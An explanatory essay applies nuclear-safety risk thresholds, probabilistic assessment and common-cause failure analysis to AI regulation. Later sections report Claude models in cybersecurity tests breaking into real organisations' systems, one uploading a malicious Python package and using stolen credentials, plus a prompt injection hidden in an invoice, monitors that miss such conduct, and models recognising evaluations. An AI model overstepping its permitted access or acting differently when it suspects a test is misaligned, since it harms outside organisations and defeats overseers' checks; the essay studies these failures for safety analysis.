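The European Union has come close to asking AI companies for a figure of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it commit to setting and justifying criteria for acceptable risk, and to using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the results with measurable tiers defined in advance. Each company writes its own criteria, so two companies could accept very different probabilities for the same accident.

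The AI Act sets a threshold for computing power, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the rules with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Such an indicator is easy to check, but it can become a poor guide to risk within a few years, so somebody has to keep updating it.

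AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards if tests show that a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all built their first safety frameworks this way. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They found that government agencies usually define acceptable risk in those industries, while AI companies mostly govern themselves, using loosely defined conditions and responses. Sweden's practice and Part 53 make the contrast weaker for nuclear power than they suggest, although a Swedish operator or an American applicant still has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse a licence.

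Capability thresholds, like the NEA group's indicators, can be checked without anyone having to defend an accident probability. A company can test a model before releasing it, and an outsider can repeat the test. A legal limit of $10^{-4}$ a year would be hard to enforce on a system with no record of comparable accidents, and it might reward whichever company made the most optimistic assumptions.

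However, a capability threshold does not specify how safe a model must be. Once a model crosses it, the company adds safeguards, but the threshold sets no limit on how often they may fail. It also does not depend on the scale of use, which made most of the difference in the hospital example, so a model with ten users and a model with ten million could pass the same test. A regulator could not add up the risk from several companies, because the threshold does not provide a risk figure for each one.

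INSAG's compromise would suit AI fairly well. It wanted regulators to judge a plant mainly by the quality of its layers of protection, and to treat a probabilistic goal as "a desirable figure of merit" that was achievable but clearly better than barely acceptable. For AI, a public authority could publish a provisional probability for each severity of accident, as the ICRP did for practices without operating experience. Companies would then have to explain why their capability thresholds and safeguards should keep accidents within those probabilities. The explanations would often be weak at first, but outsiders could see where. At present, a company can promise safeguards without stating what failure rate it considers tolerable.

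### Certain costs and rare accidents

Making an accident less likely usually has a drawback in daily operation. Inspections, for example, give staff an extra dose. INSAG also described a plant that stores waste on site to reduce its routine releases. This spares the public a small normal exposure, but the workers receive some of it instead and also face a possible accident with the stored waste. The ICRP had advised giving equal weight to the collective doses of workers and the public, but had no guidance on combining normal and potential exposures. INSAG reported that in practice people compared the options case by case, often without numbers.

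In the IAEA Bulletin, Valentin described an indirect method for small accidents. Operators first reduce normal exposure as far as is reasonable. They then use the cancer risk from the remaining average dose as the target for the risk from potential exposure, and change the design and procedures until the accident risk is about that low.

AI developers face the same kind of choice. If a human approves every transfer by the customer-accounts agent, customers wait longer, and the company can measure that delay but not the thefts or errors that the approvals prevented. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also turns away some medical students, who complain, while nobody reports any attack it prevented. A manager who compares only measured quantities will tend to remove such checks, so the comparison should include a separate written entry for the possible accident, with a description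 and at least a rough probability.

### Consequences too severe for any probability

INSAG-9 argues in paragraph 62 that no accident's consequences are so severe that only a probability of zero is tolerable. It points out that aircraft fly over cities with sports stadiums, where one crash could kill many thousands of people, and that people live in valleys below major dams. Society could avoid both risks but accepts them because the benefits seem large enough.

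INSAG also argued more generally that, whatever worst case somebody proposes, it is usually possible to imagine a worse and less likely one. Doing nothing could also lead to some extremely improbable disaster, so a rule against every such possibility would forbid both acting and not acting. INSAG added that it would be wrong to apply the rule only to a few selected activities, though it conceded that the question is harder when the benefits are controversial.

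The general argument succeeds against an absolute rule, because a rule that forbids every option cannot help anyone choose. The examples are much less persuasive for an accident that could end humanity. After a dam fails, the survivors can compensate the victims and learn to build better dams, but extinction would leave no survivors. The examples also differ from an AI catastrophe in how far people consent to the risk. People under a flight path have not exactly chosen the risk, but they usually benefit from air travel and can vote for governments that regulate it. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no vote in the countries where companies build the systems, and future generations cannot vote anywhere.

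The individual limit does not help with an accident that kills everyone. Each person's conditional probability of death would be one, so INSAG's limit would allow a single developer a one in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction every year. The Dutch formula, which was not designed for such a case, would allow a yearly probability of only about $10^{-23}$ for eight billion deaths. INSAG thought it unwise to claim accident probabilities much below $10^{-6}$. A person could therefore agree with paragraph 62 that some probability of extinction would be tolerable, and still oppose a system because nobody could show that its probability of causing extinction was that low.

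Paragraph 62 is also about "minute probabilities". The survey median of 5–10% for human extinction from AI, which the former ExxonMobil engineer used, is far too high to count as minute. Anyone who thinks such estimates are even roughly right cannot use INSAG's argument to dismiss the danger. The argument is much more justified for someone who puts the probability at one in a billion.

The reply about inaction is still partly right. A world that refuses advanced AI might fail to stop a pandemic that AI could have stopped, and people will die of diseases that it might have cured sooner. But these possibilities do not simply cancel the risk of extinction, because they have their own probabilities and most of them would leave survivors. A government can also reverse a decision to wait, which gives delay an advantage missing from INSAG's argument. The size of that advantage depends on how many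 people would die and how much safer the system would become during the delay.

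## Judging a claim that an accident is very unlikely

A regulator who asks for an accident probability of $10^{-5}$ a year has to decide whether to believe a plant owner who reports that figure. Nobody can directly observe a probability that small, so the owner calculates it, usually with PSA.

### How PSA produces a number

ICRP Publication 64 describes the steps. An assessor chooses the outcome to avoid, such as a damaged reactor core, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it. For each event, the assessor draws an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the component faults that could cause it. Failure rates come from operating records and tests, or from expert judgement where there are no records.

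Suppose a plant's main cooling pump stops once in ten years on average. The backup pump fails to start if it is defective, with probability $10^{-3}$, or if it has no power. It has no power only if the electricity grid is down ($10^{-2}$) and the diesel generator also fails ($5 \times 10^{-2}$), which together give $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The backup therefore fails about 1.5 times in 1,000. If the operators then fail to restore cooling one time in 100, the yearly probability of core damage from this sequence is

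$$10^{-1} \times 1.5 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$$

A real assessment adds up a great many such sequences by computer.

The ICRP warned that the total is not an accurate prediction of how often accidents will happen. Assessors have trouble modelling software faults, attitudes to safety at a plant, and people who actively do the wrong thing. The NEA group thought PSA was often more useful for comparing contributions to risk than for estimating the total. In the example, halving the operators' failure rate halves the total, while halving the generator's reduces it by only a sixth. That comparison can still be useful even if the rate of pump stoppages is wrong by a factor of ten.

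### The model behind the number

INSAG-9 argues in its annex that every probability depends on a model, whether or not anyone has stated it. If an unfamiliar coin lands heads five times in a row, the five tosses are not enough to tell whether it is a fair coin or one with two heads. The chance of another head is 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads.

Failure records have the same problem. If records show that one valve in 1,000 fails, every valve may have a small chance of failing, or the factory may have made one bad valve in every thousand. In the second case, the average failure rate is a poor guide to the valve in a particular plant.

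Expert judgement does not remove the difficulty, because experts use different models too. INSAG cited a 1977 study by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in which people were wrong more than 10% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right.

### Failures that share a cause

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) calculates a very low accident probability by multiplying the moderate probabilities of separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. INSAG wrote that independence "must not be taken for granted" and that only critical study of the system can establish it.

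The pump example contains a mistake of this kind. If grid failures cause one in five of the main pump's stoppages, the grid is already down when the backup needs it. The backup then fails about 5% of the time, and the yearly probability of core damage rises to about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, more than seven times the first answer, even though every component is as reliable as before.

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, $\beta$, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that also disable its partner. This is a standard calculation, but it is not INSAG-9's own. For two safeguards that each fail with probability $q$ when needed,

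$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2$$

If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0.1% | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 5% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 50% | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |

If 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause, the pair is about 50 times more likely to fail than multiplying their separate failure probabilities suggests. A third safeguard of the same design would hardly help if the common cause disabled all three.

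### Dropping a sequence and exempting a source

An assessor cannot study every imaginable accident sequence, so INSAG accepted that a probabilistic safety assessment may leave out those with negligible probabilities. But it held that a regulator should not exempt a dangerous source because an accident seems improbable. A source that could do serious harm must be highly radioactive, and INSAG called exempting such a source "inconceivable".

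For normal exposure, regulators can exempt some sources that give people only about 10 microsieverts a year, a hundredth of the public dose limit. The ICRP found no similar basis for exempting potential exposures. It added that leaving a sequence of events out of an assessment does not mean the sequence cannot happen. A regulator may exclude an event such as a large meteorite strike because nobody can influence it, rather than because it is unlikely.

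Accident sequences that are each negligible may not be negligible together. A thousand sequences, each with a probability of $10^{-8}$ a year, add up to $10^{-5}$ a year. If each accident is certain to kill the person concerned, that total equals INSAG's whole limit for individual risk. INSAG therefore wanted a very low probability cut-off for ignoring sequences wherever nobody had studied the dependences between failures.

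The ICRP also cautioned, in paragraph 89 of Publication 64, that assessors can almost never guarantee that they have identified every accident sequence, so they cannot justify a very low total probability. INSAG warned against claiming much less than $10^{-6}$ a year for the same reason. It thought claims below $10^{-7}$ were usually very difficult to demonstrate, even if the plant was that safe.

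### What an accident-free record proves

Years of operation without an accident, which owners may also cite, are weak evidence that an accident is very unlikely. By the Poisson formula, a plant with a one in 40 chance of an accident each year has a 37% chance of completing 40 years without one.

The same formula shows how much experience would be enough. Suppose that $n$ trials produce no failures. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the owner needs so many trials that a rate of $p$ would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

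$$e^{-np} \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{3}{p} \text{ (approximately)}$$

Showing that the rate of core damage is below $10^{-5}$ per reactor-year would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a case, or about 750 years with roughly 400 reactors in operation. By the same rule, showing that common causes account for less than 0.1% of failures would take about 3,000 recorded failures, none of them from a common cause.

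The trials must also be representative of the conditions in which the system will work. Forty years of safe operation without a large earthquake are weak evidence that the system would withstand one.

### Core damage and the nuclear record

INSAG's 1988 report INSAG-3 set a target frequency for severe core damage of less than about $10^{-4}$ a year at existing plants and $10^{-5}$ at future ones. By 2026, the world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The three best-known core-damage accidents were at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. They damaged five reactors, because one tsunami disabled the power supplies of three at Fukushima.

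Counting accidents gives a rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor-year, and counting reactors gives $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Both are above the target of $10^{-4}$ for existing plants, but three accidents are too few to prove much. If the true rate were $10^{-4}$, the Poisson formula gives a 32% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. At $10^{-5}$ the chance is only about one in 900, so the historical fleet as a whole was almost certainly not that safe. The record since 1988 fits INSAG's target better. Only one of the three accidents, Fukushima, happened in that period, and a rate of $10^{-4}$ would predict about 1.5.

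The physicist Suvrat Raju made a stronger criticism in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016). He used Bayesian methods, which update an initial estimate as evidence arrives, to compare the industry's PSA results with the accident record. He concluded that the record was enough to reject those results with very high confidence.

Defenders of PSA can reply that the record mixes designs and countries, and that owners improved their plants after each accident. Raju considered this and argued that his conclusion held for any reasonable variation in safety standards over time and between regions. The reply is still fair for a particular new plant, since a record of older reactors cannot refute a claim about a different design, though it cannot support the claim either. Defenders can also say, as the ICRP does, that PSA was never meant to forecast accident frequencies, but then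 owners should not use its results as forecasts.

### When the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg took the problem of model error further in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about very small calculated risks of global disaster, such as the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the safety argument is sound, then

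$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A published calculation usually gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is $10^{-9}$, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a probability of one in 1,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds $10^{-6}$ to the probability of the disaster, a thousand times the published figure. If the experts are as overconfident as the people in the 1977 study, and the chance of a flaw is 10%, the total probability is about $10^{-4}$.

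$P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ is usually very hard to estimate. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and most systems with a flawed safety analysis do not cause a disaster. INSAG recognized part of this difficulty in 1995, when it wrote that a decision-maker could give the model's validity a subjective probability, but that no further model existed for checking that probability. The formula therefore cannot give a trustworthy total probability of $X$. It does show that estimating $P(X \mid A)$ more precisely soon stops being useful, and that the next effort should go into finding mistakes in the argument.

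### Shared causes in AI safeguards

AI safeguards are especially likely to share causes of failure. Suppose the company with the customer-accounts agent replaces its human approver with a second copy of the same model. A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent follows it. The second copy reads the same invoice and has the same weaknesses, so the share of common failures could easily be far above 5%. If it were 50%, two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together about once in 2,000, only half as often as one safeguard alone.

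A different model would help, but perhaps not very much if its developer trained it on similar data. This matters in practice because developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute.

Accidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how such layers can fail together. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 test runs. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen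 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The same outside partner built all the tests, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products, so the only remaining protections were the isolation and the model's own restraint. The isolation failed, and the false statement about internet access gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic later tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as a simulation based on the model's reasoning. The safeguards on a released product would probably have done better, since Anthropic found that one set would have blocked all three original incidents.

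Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but like the average over good and bad valves, this average over ordinary tests can hide a danger concentrated in a few unusual situations. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic was cautious about applying these results to the real world, but they suggest that the danger is concentrated in this way.

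The incidents are also an example of the ICRP's unidentified sequences. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour so far from what the company intended. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Tests that the model may recognise

A company whose agents do ten million tasks a day could collect three million failure-free tasks in about seven hours. By the $3/p$ rule, that would show a failure rate below one in a million, but only for tasks like those. If no fraudster attacked during those seven hours, the company would have learned very little about how often its agents fail when someone tries to defraud them.

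Some models also recognise that they may be in a test. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An assessor who wanted 3,000 runs without that suspicion would need about 75,000 runs in total. Even in the remaining 4%, the tasks might be unusual, or the model might have suspected a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

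A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it behaves differently. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But people testing a model still have to consider whether it has noticed the test, which a nuclear engineer testing a valve does not. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the institute's findings, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

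Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September the company was testing Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. To show a yearly accident rate below $10^{-4}$, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without an accident, which is equivalent to running 10,000 independent installations for three years. Few models stay unchanged for three years, so an assessor has to justify applying evidence from an old model to a new one.

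### A low-risk claim under review

AI developers often express low probabilities in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely". It supports this rating with four narrower claims, in which such misalignment is rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their behaviour.

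Several moderate reassurances can justify a stronger one if they are independent, but these may not be. If a model can hide its aims during an assessment, an earlier model may have done the same, and both lines of evidence would be wrong for the same reason. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also separately claims that the company has considered enough routes to harm, which the ICRP thought assessors could almost never guarantee.

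Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

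Calling an AI accident unlikely because the model is weak is a bit like calling an irradiation room safe because its radiation source is weak. The reasoning holds while the source stays weak, but it doesn't show that the lock on the room works. It may not hold for the next AI model, which could be considerably stronger.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion more readily than the evidence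 for it, which a regulator who recorded only "METR agrees" would miss.

### Safety cases and fixed barriers

In a safety case, a developer or operator sets out the reasons for thinking that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended use, and backs them with evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and some AI developers now include it in their safety policies. It is useful here mainly because a critic can challenge each step separately, including any step that assumes independence.

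Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers test their planes too, but their argument also depends on design decisions made long before the first flight. The statistics support this criticism, because a case that consists mostly of clean test results can never be stronger than the $3/p$ rule allows, and it will be weaker if the tests are unrepresentative.

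Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful answer in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine probabilistic and deterministic methods, and they recommend the same for AI. Developers would estimate the probabilities of a broad range of scenarios, while deterministic guarantees would cover the outcomes that society finds unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues also want safety cases to draw on these risk models, since a safety case alone does not estimate how likely or severe each harm is.

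Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees about the behaviour of current AI models are out of reach because developers cannot fully explain how the models work. Engineers design a reactor from parts they understand, whereas developers produce an AI model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data. Touzet and colleagues call for research on AI whose safety people can verify.

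Some deterministic assessment is possible without that research, because the assessor can simply assume that the model fails. The company with the accounts agent can assume that the agent will try to empty every account, then ask what would stop it. If the bank's own software blocks the agent from moving more than $500 a day without a human signature, that limit caps the loss whatever the agent's motives. This works much less well for a model that gives someone advice on making a weapon, since no outside software can limit what the person does with the advice.

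Even a simple barrier can fail, as it did in the misconfigured tests. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation is also much easier to check than a model's intentions. Before each test, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment and cancel the run if the page loads.
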